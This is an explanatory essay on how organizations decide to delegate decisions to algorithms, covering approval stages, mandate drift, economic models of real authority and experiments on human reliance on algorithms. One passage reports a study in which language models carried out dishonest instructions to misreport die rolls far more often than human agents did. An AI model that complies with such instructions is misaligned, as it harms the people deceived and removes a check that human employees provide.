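# How organizations decide to delegate decisions to algorithmic systems

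## What delegating a decision to an algorithm involves

An organization delegates a decision to an algorithm when it lets software make, or largely make, a decision that an employee would otherwise make. Welfare agencies use such software to select claims for investigation, banks use it to grant or refuse credit, and employers use it to screen applicants and schedule shifts. "Automated decision system" is the general term for software that makes a decision about a case or produces a score or recommendation that someone uses to make it. Researchers use the term "algorithmic management" when software does all or part of a manager's work of instructing, monitoring or evaluating staff. More recently, organizations have started using AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions such as running commands or sending messages. These organizations have had to decide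 what an agent may do without being asked.

Researchers mainly study who approves the delegation, what evidence the approvers require first, and what happens to their approval once the system is running. The approvers agree to a mandate, which sets out the system's purpose, the population it covers, its powers and its safeguards. A system can stay within its mandate for years or depart from it within months.

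### Formal and real authority

Decision authority is the right to settle a question for an organization, so that others must act on the result. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide under law, contract or policy, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision, whoever holds the formal right. In their example, a company's shareholders have little control over the board, while top executives may dominate the board but rubber-stamp the projects that divisions propose.

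Formal and real authority can lie with different people when one knows more than the other. A superior can always reverse a subordinate's proposal, but if she knows much less than he does and their aims are not too far apart, reversing it blindly risks a worse result, so she approves it. Aghion and Tirole add that a superior with too many matters to decide has little time to learn about any of them and ends up approving many proposals that do not serve her interests. Their argument concerns people, but it applies easily to software. An official who signs a benefit refusal has formal authority over it, but if she has a queue of cases and only an unexplained score for each, much of the real authority lies with the people who built the model and chose its settings.

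SCHUFA, a German company, sells banks scores that predict whether a person will repay a loan, and the banks then grant or refuse the credit. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the score is itself an automated decision, prohibited in principle, if the banks give it "a determining role" (press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices*, 2023). The court relied on facts from the German court that referred the case. According to that court, banks almost always refused applicants with low scores, although they were formally free to lend to them (legal commentary on Verfassungsblog, 2023).

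### Advice, veto and sole decision

A hypothetical benefits agency pays housing support to 30,000 households and employs twelve investigators. It buys software that gives each claim a fraud score from 0 to 100. The agency could show the score to an investigator, who reads the file and decides what to do. It could have the software stop payment after ten days unless an officer objects. Or it could have the software stop payment immediately and send the claimant a letter, without any staff involvement. All three arrangements use the same model, data and score. They differ only in a few settings and the office procedure around them, so an outsider cannot tell from a description of the software alone how much the agency has delegated.

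*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out ten levels of automation, from a person working without help to a computer acting alone. At levels in between, the computer recommends one option or acts unless someone vetoes it in time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a coarser scale, in which the person is "in the loop" (approving each decision), "on the loop" (watching, and stepping in on exceptions) or "over the loop" (setting objectives and reviewing totals). The usual way to keep a person in the loop with an AI agent is the permission prompt, in which the agent requests approval before taking a particular action. Switching these prompts off takes the user out of the loop, even though the agent itself stays the same.

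Some regulators count algorithmic advice as delegation. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* treats a decision as partly automated even when the system only shows an officer a score or a summary and the officer makes the final decision. It excludes software that only applies a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18, because applying the rule doesn't require judgment. Under the guide, the agency's fraud score is in scope as soon as an investigator sees it.

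### Where someone can say yes or no

Organizations rarely decide to delegate in a single moment. The agency's fraud score passes through nine points where someone could stop it or attach conditions, and different people are involved at each.

The proposal comes from the head of the fraud unit, perhaps after a vendor's demonstration, and goes to the director of operations. What they write down at this stage is the first draft of the mandate. For this reason, *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021), a framework for making such systems open to later scrutiny, counts commissioning as a stage of the decision process and asks for records of a system's aims and rationale. It also treats procurement as a stage with its own records. Claimants and front-line staff seldom take part in these discussions. The agency decision-makers interviewed for *Studying Up Public Sector AI* (Kawakami, Coston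 and colleagues, 2024) saw gaps in knowledge and power between themselves and these groups, and wanted practical help in involving them.

At the **budget** point, the finance director, or an elected council above a certain sum, can refuse the money. A donated system can bypass this check. *Want Accountable AI in Government?*, a Tech Policy Press article by researchers who studied city purchasing, describes a system that a city received as a gift. Because no money changed hands, nothing triggered a council debate, and council members did not know the arrangement existed.

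The agency's lawyers and privacy officer are responsible for the **legal check**. They ask whether the agency may use claimants' data in this way, and whether a statute reserves the decision for an official. A lawyer who first hears of a system after the agency has paid for it cannot easily object. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* tells federal departments to consult their lawyers at the concept stage, before anyone develops or buys anything. An impact assessment is a structured document that estimates a system's effects and risks, usually before use. The Canadian one is a questionnaire that also records the name of the senior official responsible for the program.

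The next step is the **purchase**. Procurement, the process of buying or otherwise acquiring a system from outside, brings in people who may know little about fraud or statistics. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities. One employee showed the researchers a past technology purchase in which ten colleagues had each scored the vendors from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan. Only some cities put every contract before the council, and the IT department's role ranged from being able to block a purchase to giving advice only if asked. The cities also had to sign a contract before they could access systems behind a vendor's paywall. In the agency's case, the purchasing committee would therefore approve the system largely on the vendor's own figures.

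The **technical test** on the agency's own claims may well happen only at this stage, when there is already a contract. It should take the form of model validation, in which people who did not build the model check that it works for its stated use. The agency's analysts or a university might do this. A good test can still stop the system.

The head of the agency usually has to sign off on the launch of an algorithmic system, though the level of approval can depend on the stakes. Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the government amended in 2025, systems in the lower two of four impact levels needed no special approval to operate. Systems at the third level needed approval from the department's top official, and those at the fourth needed it from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. Some scholars want political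 scrutiny to begin much earlier. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) proposes that an agency justify an algorithm in a written report, which the public or a democratically accountable body must approve before the agency adopts the algorithm.

Amsterdam rejected a system after piloting it. Its model, Smart Check, used 15 data points to label applications for social assistance as worth investigating or not. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, the city ran the pilot from April to July 2023, with an employee checking the labels, and planned to decide afterwards whether to use the system. The city had already revised the model once because testing showed bias. Some bias remained in the live pilot, including against women, and the city dropped the system, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's page about a joint press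 investigation. Because the pilot involved real applicants, it would already count as full use under Canada's guide, which treats a pilot that way as soon as its outputs contribute to decisions about actual clients.

**Threshold setting** affects how many households come under suspicion and how thoroughly each is reviewed. Suppose that a score above 80 sends a claim to an investigator, and that 1,500 claims a year score that high. The twelve investigators have 12,000 hours a year between them, or eight hours a file. If an analyst lowers the threshold to 70 and the number of files rises to 4,000, each gets three hours. An analyst and a team leader often settle the threshold between themselves. *Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions* (2024), summarising earlier research, describes data professionals who end up with too much discretion over matters central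 to a public body's mandate. Managers may resist this. *Navigating Power Dynamics in the Public Sector*, which draws on 30 interviews in one large public institution, found tensions among operational managers, central analysts and a growing group of in-house analysts, and links these tensions to the use of AI.

A threshold is also less flexible than the judgment it replaces. Dedyaev (2026) points out in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* that a front-line official could relax a rule for one person, but relaxing a rule built into a system requires redesigning the system.

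A **change of use** should send the agency back to the proposal stage. Whether it does depends on somebody noticing the change and on a rule about which changes count. Under Canada's guide, a department must treat an existing system as new if it changes the population affected, uses the system for a related or different service, or upgrades the system's analytical capabilities. Security patches and routine maintenance do not count.

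Finally, **renewal** falls to a contract manager and the finance office, who are likely to ask about price and service before they ask whether the score still does what the director approved. The cities that Johnson and colleagues studied often did not renegotiate contracts, and vendors introduced AI features under contracts already in force. Stopping is also harder than starting. Michigan's unemployment agency switched on its fraud-detection system, MiDAS, by a single administrative decision, which by Dedyaev's count was reversed only after nine years and a $20 million settlement.

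### Three forms of drift

Drift occurs when a system's use goes beyond its mandate because its purpose expands, its power grows or human review weakens. The nearest established term is function creep, which Koops, in *The concept of function creep*, describes as the expansion of a system or technology beyond its original purposes. Drift is a little broader because it includes cases where a system keeps its purpose but comes to decide far more than anyone agreed to.

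The agency's director approved a score that ranks housing claims, for use only by investigators, with no effect on payments until an investigator has read the file. Use of the score can drift from that approval in three ways. Its purpose drifts if, a year later, the debt-collection office asks for the scores to choose which tenants to pursue first. Its power drifts if the fraud unit, short of staff, has the software suspend payment on every claim scoring above 95 before anyone has read the file. In the third case, the purpose and settings stay the same, but investigators open a file, see a score of 88, and confirm it without reading the rest.

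Somebody has to grant access or set up a data feed before the debt office can get the scores, and somebody has to change a setting before payments can stop automatically. Both acts leave a trace, and an auditor with the right logs could find out who did them and when. Koops's formal definition includes an "imperceptibly transformative" change, and Dedyaev, following him, describes expansion without an explicit decision. Their accounts are probably compatible with these acts being traceable, because the person who made the change may have thought of it as a small IT request, without anyone deciding to widen the mandate.

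Human review is a person's check of an algorithm's output before or after it takes effect. It can gradually weaken when reviewers have many files to check, even if the written procedure stays unchanged. Canada lists examples of changes that make a system new, but none concerns how carefully officers check its output. Yet this form of drift shifts as much real authority to the algorithm as the others do. It may also do harm where review matters most. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

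The obvious measure of human review is the override rate, the share of algorithmic outputs that a reviewer changes or rejects. If the agency's rate falls from 30 percent to 2, the vendor may have improved the model, or the investigators may have stopped challenging its outputs. The rate alone doesn't show which. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high rate doesn't guarantee good review either, and recommends also looking at the time reviewers spend, their reasons for rejecting outputs, and a sample of the cases. Reviewers can also come to rely on a tool less over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a study by Stevenson of judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and later drifted back toward their earlier habits.

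### The kinds of evidence

Each kind of evidence on these decisions has limits, so an account of who approves, on what evidence, and what happens next has to draw on several kinds. Economic theory predicts when delegating should be worthwhile, but not what a particular agency did. Experiments can isolate how people choose or supervise an algorithm, though the participants seldom hold an office or answer for the result. Surveys reach many managers but depend on what those managers know and will admit. Interviews and fieldwork get closer to the actual approval, in a handful of organizations. Purchasing files, impact assessments and audits document what someone asked for at a given date, often before the system was used on any cases. Courts and inquiries can compel testimony about who really decided, but they mostly examine systems that somebody challenged. *Beyond Explanation* (2026), a study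 of people's rights to evidence about algorithms, catalogues disputes over government benefits, including those over Australia's Robodebt debt-recovery scheme and Michigan's MiDAS. It would have no reason to include a system that worked without dispute, or one whose victims never complained. Long case histories follow a mandate over years, one system at a time. Usage records from AI agents cover great numbers of actions and approvals without showing why anyone agreed, while AI companies' disclosures about their own agents contain only what the companies chose to publish.

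## What theories of delegation predict

In economic models of delegation, a superior gives up control of a decision to someone who knows more about it or has more reason to find out. Aghion and Tirole used a mathematical model of this trade-off to distinguish formal from real authority, and other economists have since adapted their model to AI.

### A model of real authority

The model has a principal, who holds formal authority, and an agent, here a human subordinate. They choose one of several projects, or none. The principal's best project brings her a benefit B. The agent's best project brings the principal, on average, only a share α of B, so an α close to 1 means that their aims nearly coincide. Neither knows at first which project is which, and at least one is so bad that nobody would choose blindly. Both make an effort to find out. The principal succeeds with probability E and the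 agent with probability e, and whoever fails learns nothing.

A principal who has learned the payoffs picks the option she prefers. If only the agent has learned them, the principal accepts his proposal. The agent therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E) × e, where E is the probability that the principal learns the payoffs and e is the probability that the agent does.

Suppose the agent is fraud-scoring software that produces a usable recommendation on 95 percent of files, so e is 0.95. If an investigator has enough time to form her own view of 90 percent of files, the software has real authority over (1 − 0.9) × 0.95 = 0.095 of them. If her caseload grows until she can form her own view of only 10 percent, that share rises to 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. Nobody has approved this change, and she is still the decision-maker under the mandate and can reject any score. The software's share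 has grown because she knows less about each file, perhaps after a manager lowered a threshold or left a post vacant.

The agency may not notice. Leaving aside the cost of the investigator's time, its expected benefit per file falls only from 99 to 91 percent of B when α is 0.95, but from 95 to 53 percent when α is 0.5. The loss therefore depends heavily on whether the score measures what the agency cares about.

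The analogy with software fails in one respect, because software doesn't try harder when reviewers leave it alone. Human agents work harder when they expect fewer interruptions, and this extra initiative is a main reason to delegate. Aghion and Tirole show that the best-run firm in their model gives its managers more subordinates than they can properly supervise, as a credible promise not to interfere. An agency that overloads its software reviewers loses control without gaining initiative, except perhaps from the vendor's staff.

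Real authority depends on more than caseload. Urgent decisions get a more cursory check. When several superiors share the benefit of a project, each may check less and rely on the others, which could easily happen among an agency's lawyers, finance office and IT department. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) adds that an AI system can acquire real authority by supplying the options and framing the trade-offs, even if managers keep the formal sign-off. A manager who studies all three options on her screen still won't consider a fourth that the system left out. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says organizations need to determine how many AI agents one expert can oversee without too much fatigue or error.

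### Why a better AI can weaken human effort

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, put an AI and a human employee into this model. E is now the capability of an AI that searches for the principal, and e is the employee's chance of learning the payoffs himself. When the AI succeeds, it identifies the project the principal would want. The employee has his own preferences, like a truck driver who would rather take a route through a friend's town.

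If the AI has the final say, the employee's findings matter only when the AI finds nothing, which happens with probability 1 − E. As the AI improves, his effort is wasted more often, so he puts in less. Giving him the final say makes him work harder, but his effort still falls as the AI improves, because he can use its recommendation whenever he has none of his own.

In one of the paper's worked cases, the employee's cost of effort is such that, under AI authority, effort e equals 1 − E, where E is the AI's capability. The principal then receives E + α(1 − E)², as a share of B. With α at 0.8, she gets 0.8 without an AI but only about 0.69 with an AI whose capability is 0.375, because the loss from the employee's reduced effort outweighs the AI's contribution. She does better with the AI than without it only if its capability exceeds 0.75. If the employee keeps authority, that threshold rises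 to 0.8.

A principal in this position might deliberately limit the AI's performance. She might also prefer an AI biased toward choices the employee dislikes, so that he works to avoid them. Neither approach makes sense if his aims are far from hers or if his effort hardly responds to the AI. If the AI is nearly perfect, she should let it decide. The model also assumes that everyone knows E and that the employee works only for what he gains from the choice. Cities that rely on a vendor's figures when buying a system don't know E, and many caseworkers are also motivated by professional standards. The result is therefore more useful as a mechanism to look for than as a forecast.

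Paying people to stay alert also gets more expensive as the software improves. Suppose a reviewer will check a file carefully only if she expects to earn at least $10 for it, a careful check catches any error, and her employer pays her only for the errors she finds. If the software errs on one file in ten, she must be paid $100 per error. If it errs on one in a hundred, she must be paid $1,000. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this problem the "human-AI contracting paradox". According to Knowledge at Wharton's summary, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, they find that a rational leader may delay adopting a better system, or drop the oversight and accept occasional failures. The summary recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that reviewers know where to look.

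*Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) reaches a similar result with a different model. Careful work always succeeds, and minimal work succeeds only some of the time, say 80 percent. The employer sees the result but not the effort. Suppose the worker counts the extra effort of careful work as equal to losing 2 in pay. Care raises the chance of success by 0.2, so the employer must pay at least 2 ÷ 0.2 = 10 for success to make care worthwhile. The paper assumes that AI makes minimal work much easier and careful work only slightly easier, which widens the gap in effort. If the gap grows from 2 to 3, the minimum payment rises to 15. Some employers will then stop paying for care and redesign the job around narrower, merely satisfactory work, cutting verification among other things.

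An employee may also delegate to AI without a decision from anyone above her. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses how much to hand over and how hard to check it. In the paper's default example, she succeeds at 75 percent of tasks and the AI at 65 percent. She gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while her institution gains 14 and loses 12. If she cannot spot the AI's errors and the effort of doing a task herself lowers her payoff by 2.5, handing everything over raises her payoff from 2.0 to 3.1 and lowers the institution's from 6.75 to 4.9. She delegates because she has less at stake than her employer, not because she is lazy or mistaken about the AI. In this model, a worker's best choice is to delegate everything or nothing, so two people with almost equal skill at checking can behave in opposite ways.

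### What a decision costs

An agency's finance office would probably compare the options by cost per case. In an invented example, an employee costs 30 per decision and gets 8 percent of decisions wrong, while an algorithm costs 1 and gets 10 percent wrong. Human review adds 10 per decision and catches a share c of the algorithm's errors. Each error causes 500 in damage, but the agency may not bear all of it.

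| Who decides | Agency bears 500 per error | Agency bears 100 per error |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | 30 + 40 = 70 | 30 + 8 = 38 |
| Algorithm alone | 1 + 50 = 51 | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| Algorithm with review | 61 − 50c | 21 − 10c |

If the agency bears the full damage, the algorithm costs less than the employee despite making more errors, and review saves money once it catches more than a fifth of those errors. If the agency bears only 100 of the damage from each error, review never saves it money, because even a reviewer who caught every error would only bring the agency's cost back to 11, the same as without review. If the reviewer catches 60 percent of errors, dropping review saves the agency 4 per case and costs claimants and others 24.

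Courts and legislators can therefore make the agency pay for more of the damage. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, find that making the operator of an AI system liable can be desirable only if it leads the operator to monitor the system. If the agency pays compensation but changes nothing, the loss only moves to its budget.

Better software makes review less worthwhile here too. If the algorithm's error rate fell to 2 percent, even an agency that bears all the damage would save only 10 per case by using a perfect reviewer, who would also cost 10 per case.

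The example treats c as fixed, although the models above imply that reviewers make less effort as software improves, and experiments and usage records show failures of human review. It ignores correct decisions that a reviewer wrongly overturns. It also treats every error as equally serious, whether the agency wrongly stops a family's rent support or pays one false claim. It doesn't account for the way a wrong software setting repeats the same mistake on every similar claim until somebody finds it, while employees' mistakes tend to vary. An agency also rarely knows the 10 percent figure before it buys the software.

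The most serious omission may be volume, because organizations make more decisions when each one costs less. Employees who decide 5,000 claims a year make 400 errors, while an algorithm that the agency runs on all 30,000 of its households makes 3,000. Greater accuracy doesn't necessarily prevent this increase. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications because of AI-assisted development. Better screening halves the agency's error rate, but harmful approvals still rise by half.

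### Adjusting authority as evidence arrives

The costing treats delegation as a one-time choice, but Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes a policy under which the organization chooses again each period. The organization keeps a validated reference process and acts on a weighted average of that process's recommendation and the AI's. If the AI recommends putting 60 percent of a fund into shares, the reference process recommends 40 percent and the AI's weight is a quarter, the organization puts in 45 percent. It adjusts the weight according to the AI's record and an estimate of what could go wrong. The AI's stated confidence is a separate input, which Dixon argues should count for less than outside validation.

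He compared this policy with five simpler ones, including a fixed weight, a confidence threshold and a rule modeled on US bank regulators' guidance. In simulations, his policy scored highest when the AI was fragile, improving or good. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler rule that shrinks quickly toward the reference process did better. The comparison somewhat favors his policy, because he scored all six on the objective his policy optimizes. Weighted averages suit portfolios better than benefit claims, because an agency can't partly suspend a household's eligibility. But it could let the software decide a quarter of the claims and change that share as results came in.

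Aghion and Tirole consider a cruder arrangement, which they call contingent delegation. The agent acts without asking, and the principal can reverse his decision afterwards at a cost. If reversal costs 40, she will accept a decision that loses her 30 but reverse one that loses her 60. An organization may therefore keep a system it would no longer approve, because removing the system would cost more than the harm the organization recognizes. Dixon's policy works only if lowering the AI's weight is easy and the reference process still exists, which it does not at an agency that has dismissed its caseworkers.

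### Imitation, blame and the designers of the system

All these models assume that somebody compares costs and benefits. Three accounts from sociology and political science instead explain delegation by other motives or by changes in how the work is organized.

In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organizations in the same field come under pressure to become more alike. They copy one another especially when they are unsure what works, and consultants bring the same few models to many clients. Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, recounts one of their cases, the New York public television station WNET. The station had many small autonomous departments, but after severe budget cuts, consultants advised it to reorganize from the top down, and it came to resemble other broadcasters. The theory predicts that algorithms will spread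 among organizations that share consultants, vendors or a professional association, and that approvers will ask who else uses a system before they ask how well it works. Copying can be sensible if the first adopter tested the system properly, but if nobody did, the number of users is not evidence that the system works.

The political scientist Christopher Hood argues in *The Blame Game* (2011) that politicians and officials divide up responsibilities and choose procedures partly to avoid blame. An algorithm can help with this, because a manager can say that staff followed the procedure or that the vendor made a mistake. But blame avoidance can explain opposite choices, since a manager can blame the computer if no person is involved in the decision, or blame an officer who still has to sign it. To be testable, the theory needs a more specific prediction, such as that after a public failure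 an agency will add signatures and paperwork without giving the people who sign any more time.

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how discretion moved from caseworkers to the people who design the software. Dutch officials who awarded student grants once had great freedom. They might give a girl less because she could sew her own clothes, and a department head who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. Officials began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. But automating one step required standardizing the steps before it, and by the early 1980s the officials formally responsible for assessing applications "merely pressed a button" to accept the computer's decision. A new law formalized the arrangement in 1986, years after real authority had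 moved, much as Aghion and Tirole's model would suggest.

Whoever turned the rules on travel expenses into code still had discretion in interpreting them, and an administrative court later rejected that interpretation. Bovens and Zouridis argue that designers, legal policy staff and IT experts now make policy through such choices, as caseworkers used to, but that their accountability gets less scrutiny. They expect this shift where the law has an if-then form, cases are numerous, the organization is centralized, and efficiency-minded managers back the lawyers and system designers. They leave open whether it would reach teaching, nursing or policing. Their main evidence is two Dutch cases, student grants and traffic fines, in which people wrote the rules. When a model is trained on past cases, the comparable choices are which data to use and what the score should predict, which a lawyer may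 find harder to recognize as policy.

### Evidence that would contradict the theories

If real authority depends on what reviewers know, a heavier caseload should lower the override rate even when the software and the written rules stay the same. It would count against the theory if caseloads doubled and reviewers caught errors just as often. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their agents, but warn that an agent who expects a refusal may never make the proposal. That problem is smaller with software, unless the vendor has tuned it to produce what reviewers usually accept.

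Athey and colleagues' model implies that people should put less effort into each case when the algorithm becomes more accurate. An organization could test this by planting known errors in the files before and after an upgrade. If reviewers found the same share of those errors both times, the upgrade had not weakened their checking.

If organizations decide how much to review by expected cost, those that pay for their mistakes should review more. If agencies that must compensate claimants employed no more reviewers per case than agencies that don't have to, something other than expected cost would be determining the level of review. Imitation would look like a weak explanation if organizations often dropped systems because of their own tests while their peers kept using them. Amsterdam acted on its own results when it rejected Smart Check after a pilot, but one city can't show how common that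 is.

Blame avoidance would be hard to square with agencies that responded to a scandal by hiring reviewers and cutting caseloads. Evidence would count against Bovens and Zouridis's account if it showed that caseworkers in large, centralized, rule-bound agencies were still changing many of the computer's decisions years after automation.

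## Experiments on choosing and supervising algorithms

The economic models assume that people rely on software when doing so benefits them. Experiments can test that assumption because the researcher controls how accurate the algorithm is, what participants know about it and what they earn for a good answer.

### Choosing between an algorithm and a person

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people gave up money to avoid a statistical model after seeing it make mistakes. In their first study, 361 participants in a university laboratory played the role of admissions officers and predicted how real business students had ranked in their class, using details such as test scores and work experience. A model made the same predictions from the same data. Before the paid round, one group saw the model's results on 15 students, another saw their own results, a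 third saw both, and a control group saw neither. All participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus, which was $1 for each of ten forecasts that came within five percentiles of the truth.

Participants would have earned an average of $1.78 using the model's forecasts and $1.38 using their own. Yet those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. The published test statistics imply a correlation of about 0.38 between seeing the model's results and rejecting it (0 means no link and 1 a perfect one), based on comparing participants who saw both sets of results with those who never saw the model's. In the largest study, 1,036 online participants ranked US states by airline passengers for a bonus of up to $1. The correlation there was weaker, about 0.15, but still statistically significant,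 even though participants' errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

Dietvorst and colleagues call this tendency algorithm aversion. It may arise partly because people expect too much of algorithms. Control participants in the largest study expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got six. They also expected to get about 17 right themselves, while people actually got about two. But seeing the model's errors lowered people's confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, even though those errors were smaller than their own. Seeing their own errors did not reliably lower their confidence in themselves.

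Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, seemed to find the opposite. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them a second opinion of 163 pounds, and let them revise their guess. The true weight was 164, and accurate final answers earned a place in a $10 raffle. Some participants read that 163 was other people's average estimate, others that an algorithm had calculated it from such estimates. The researchers then measured how far each person moved toward the advice:

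weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

Someone who first estimates 143 pounds, receives advice of 163, and revises the estimate to 152 has moved 9 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, which is a weight of 0.45 on the advice. Participants gave that weight, on average, to advice labeled as coming from an algorithm. They gave the same advice a weight of 0.30 when it was labeled as coming from a person, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations.

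Both papers can be right, because Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Logg and colleagues also reran the control condition of the airline task with 403 people, who knew nothing about the model's record. Sixty-six percent chose the model over their own estimate, and 88 percent chose it over another participant's. Control participants in the earlier experiments had likewise favored the model or shown no clear preference. People apparently start out willing to rely on an algorithm and become less willing after seeing it make mistakes.

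An organization may therefore approve a system too readily after a vendor's demonstration, or reject one after testing it on its own cases, even if its staff make more mistakes than the system does. Showing the staff's error rate beside the model's may not prevent such a rejection, since the participants who saw both were among the least likely to choose the model.

Experience in a field also affects how people use advice. In another of Logg and colleagues' experiments, 70 US national security professionals and 301 lay participants online estimated the probability of events such as Britain giving notice to leave the European Union. The professionals gave little weight to advice, whether it was labeled as human or algorithmic. When it was labeled as algorithmic, they were less accurate than the lay participants, though this result rests on only three forecasts.

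People also care about keeping some control. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that participants would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025), participants played competing firms and could let a self-learning algorithm set their prices. They delegated more when they could override its decisions. A right to override may therefore make delegation easier to approve, even if no one later uses it.

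### Managers considering AI

Experiments suggest that managers consider more than accuracy. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) showed about 2,000 US and British managers one of three two-minute videos as part of a survey. One video summarized evidence that AI raises productivity, another summarized evidence that it displaces workers, and a control video gave neutral facts about AI companies. The managers then rated how likely they were to adopt AI in their teams or argue for it.

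The video about productivity had no significant average effect, and the researchers could rule out one larger than 0.2 standard deviations. Over 70 percent of the managers already viewed AI positively, so most of them may have learned nothing new from it. The video did increase support for AI among managers whose teams used AI little. The video about displacement lowered intended adoption and advocacy by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, so about two-thirds of the managers who watched it scored below the control group's average. It also reduced their planned staffing by about 0.2 standard deviations, which suggests they were not simply protecting jobs.

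*AI delegation is a management choice not a capability test*, a summary of a Harvard working paper by Colaiacovo and Koning, describes something similar among founders of new companies. Founders decide which hires to delay and which work to keep under human judgment, even when a tool could do that work well. Public managers may be harder to persuade than the private-sector enthusiasts in many surveys. *AI adoption in public administration*, an experiment on their willingness to use AI for internal management, found mostly skepticism.

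Merritt and colleagues' experiment measured stated intentions. Managers earned the same whatever they answered and did not have to defend a budget request afterward. Still, the result suggests that an approver can receive good evidence that a system works and be swayed by something else.

### Instructing a machine when cheating pays

Delegation can also change what people ask for. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) used a task in which participants report die rolls and earn more for reporting higher numbers, so they can gain by lying. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them and instructed it by writing a rule for what to report after each roll, by choosing honest or dishonest examples as training data, or by setting a goal between accuracy and profit.

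About 95 percent of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about 75 percent when they wrote rules for the machine and fewer than 20 percent when they set a goal for it. Choosing training data also led to more cheating than writing rules. These effects appeared whether participants chose to delegate or had to.

A person who sets a machine to favor profit can leave it to work out what to report, without having to spell out the lie in a rule such as "report a six whenever the die shows a two". Some participants who instructed an AI in ordinary language were just as vague. According to Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025), one told it to do what it thought right, then added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

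The researchers also compared language models with human agents given the same kinds of written instructions. People did not always request more cheating from a machine than from a person, but the machines complied far more often. Human agents followed fully dishonest instructions in roughly 25 to 40 percent of cases and the models in roughly 60 to 95 percent, depending on the task. Explicitly telling the models not to cheat on the specific task reduced compliance but usually did not end it. Later models may behave differently.

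The form of an organization's instructions to an algorithm may therefore matter as much as their content. A fraud unit's director would probably hesitate to sign a rule that suspends payments to families against whom there is no evidence. She might sign a target of recovering 10 percent more money, and a system pursuing that target could suspend the same families without anyone having written the rule. The comparison is loose, since the participants kept the money they made by cheating, while an official gains at most a better performance review. But the difference in compliance matters here too, because some employees refuse an improper order or ask for it in writing. An organization that replaces them with software loses that check, even if its managers' intentions stay the same.

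### Correcting wrong recommendations

Organizations usually rely on human reviewers to catch an algorithm's bad recommendations. Reviewers may show automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice despite signs that it is wrong, and much of the worry about human review depends on how common this bias is.

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people defer more to algorithms than to human experts. They ran three experiments with between 605 and 1,345 participants each. In the first, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some read that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not defer more to the algorithm, and the second experiment gave the same result.

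The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc use the term "selective adherence" for this tendency to follow advice when it matches a stereotype. The tendency did not differ significantly between algorithmic and human advice, so the algorithm neither created nor removed the bias.

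An override rate could easily hide selective adherence. Suppose an investigator reviews 200 wrong fraud flags, half of them against minority claimants, and rejects 20 of those and 40 of the rest. Her override rate is 30 percent, which looks like active review, but minority claimants bear 80 of the 140 errors she lets through.

The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no automation bias, and this time no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory outcomes. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more aware of discrimination. That is plausible, but the civil servants also differed in training and occupation from the citizens in the earlier experiments, and the design cannot separate these explanations. If the scandal was the cause,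 the effect might fade.

In *'Just like I thought'*, Dutch police officers used a realistic mock system for predictive policing and tended to follow its recommendations when these matched their own intuition. Explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. Such officers might catch a faulty recommendation that seems odd to them, but they would be unlikely to accept a sound one that corrects their own mistake.

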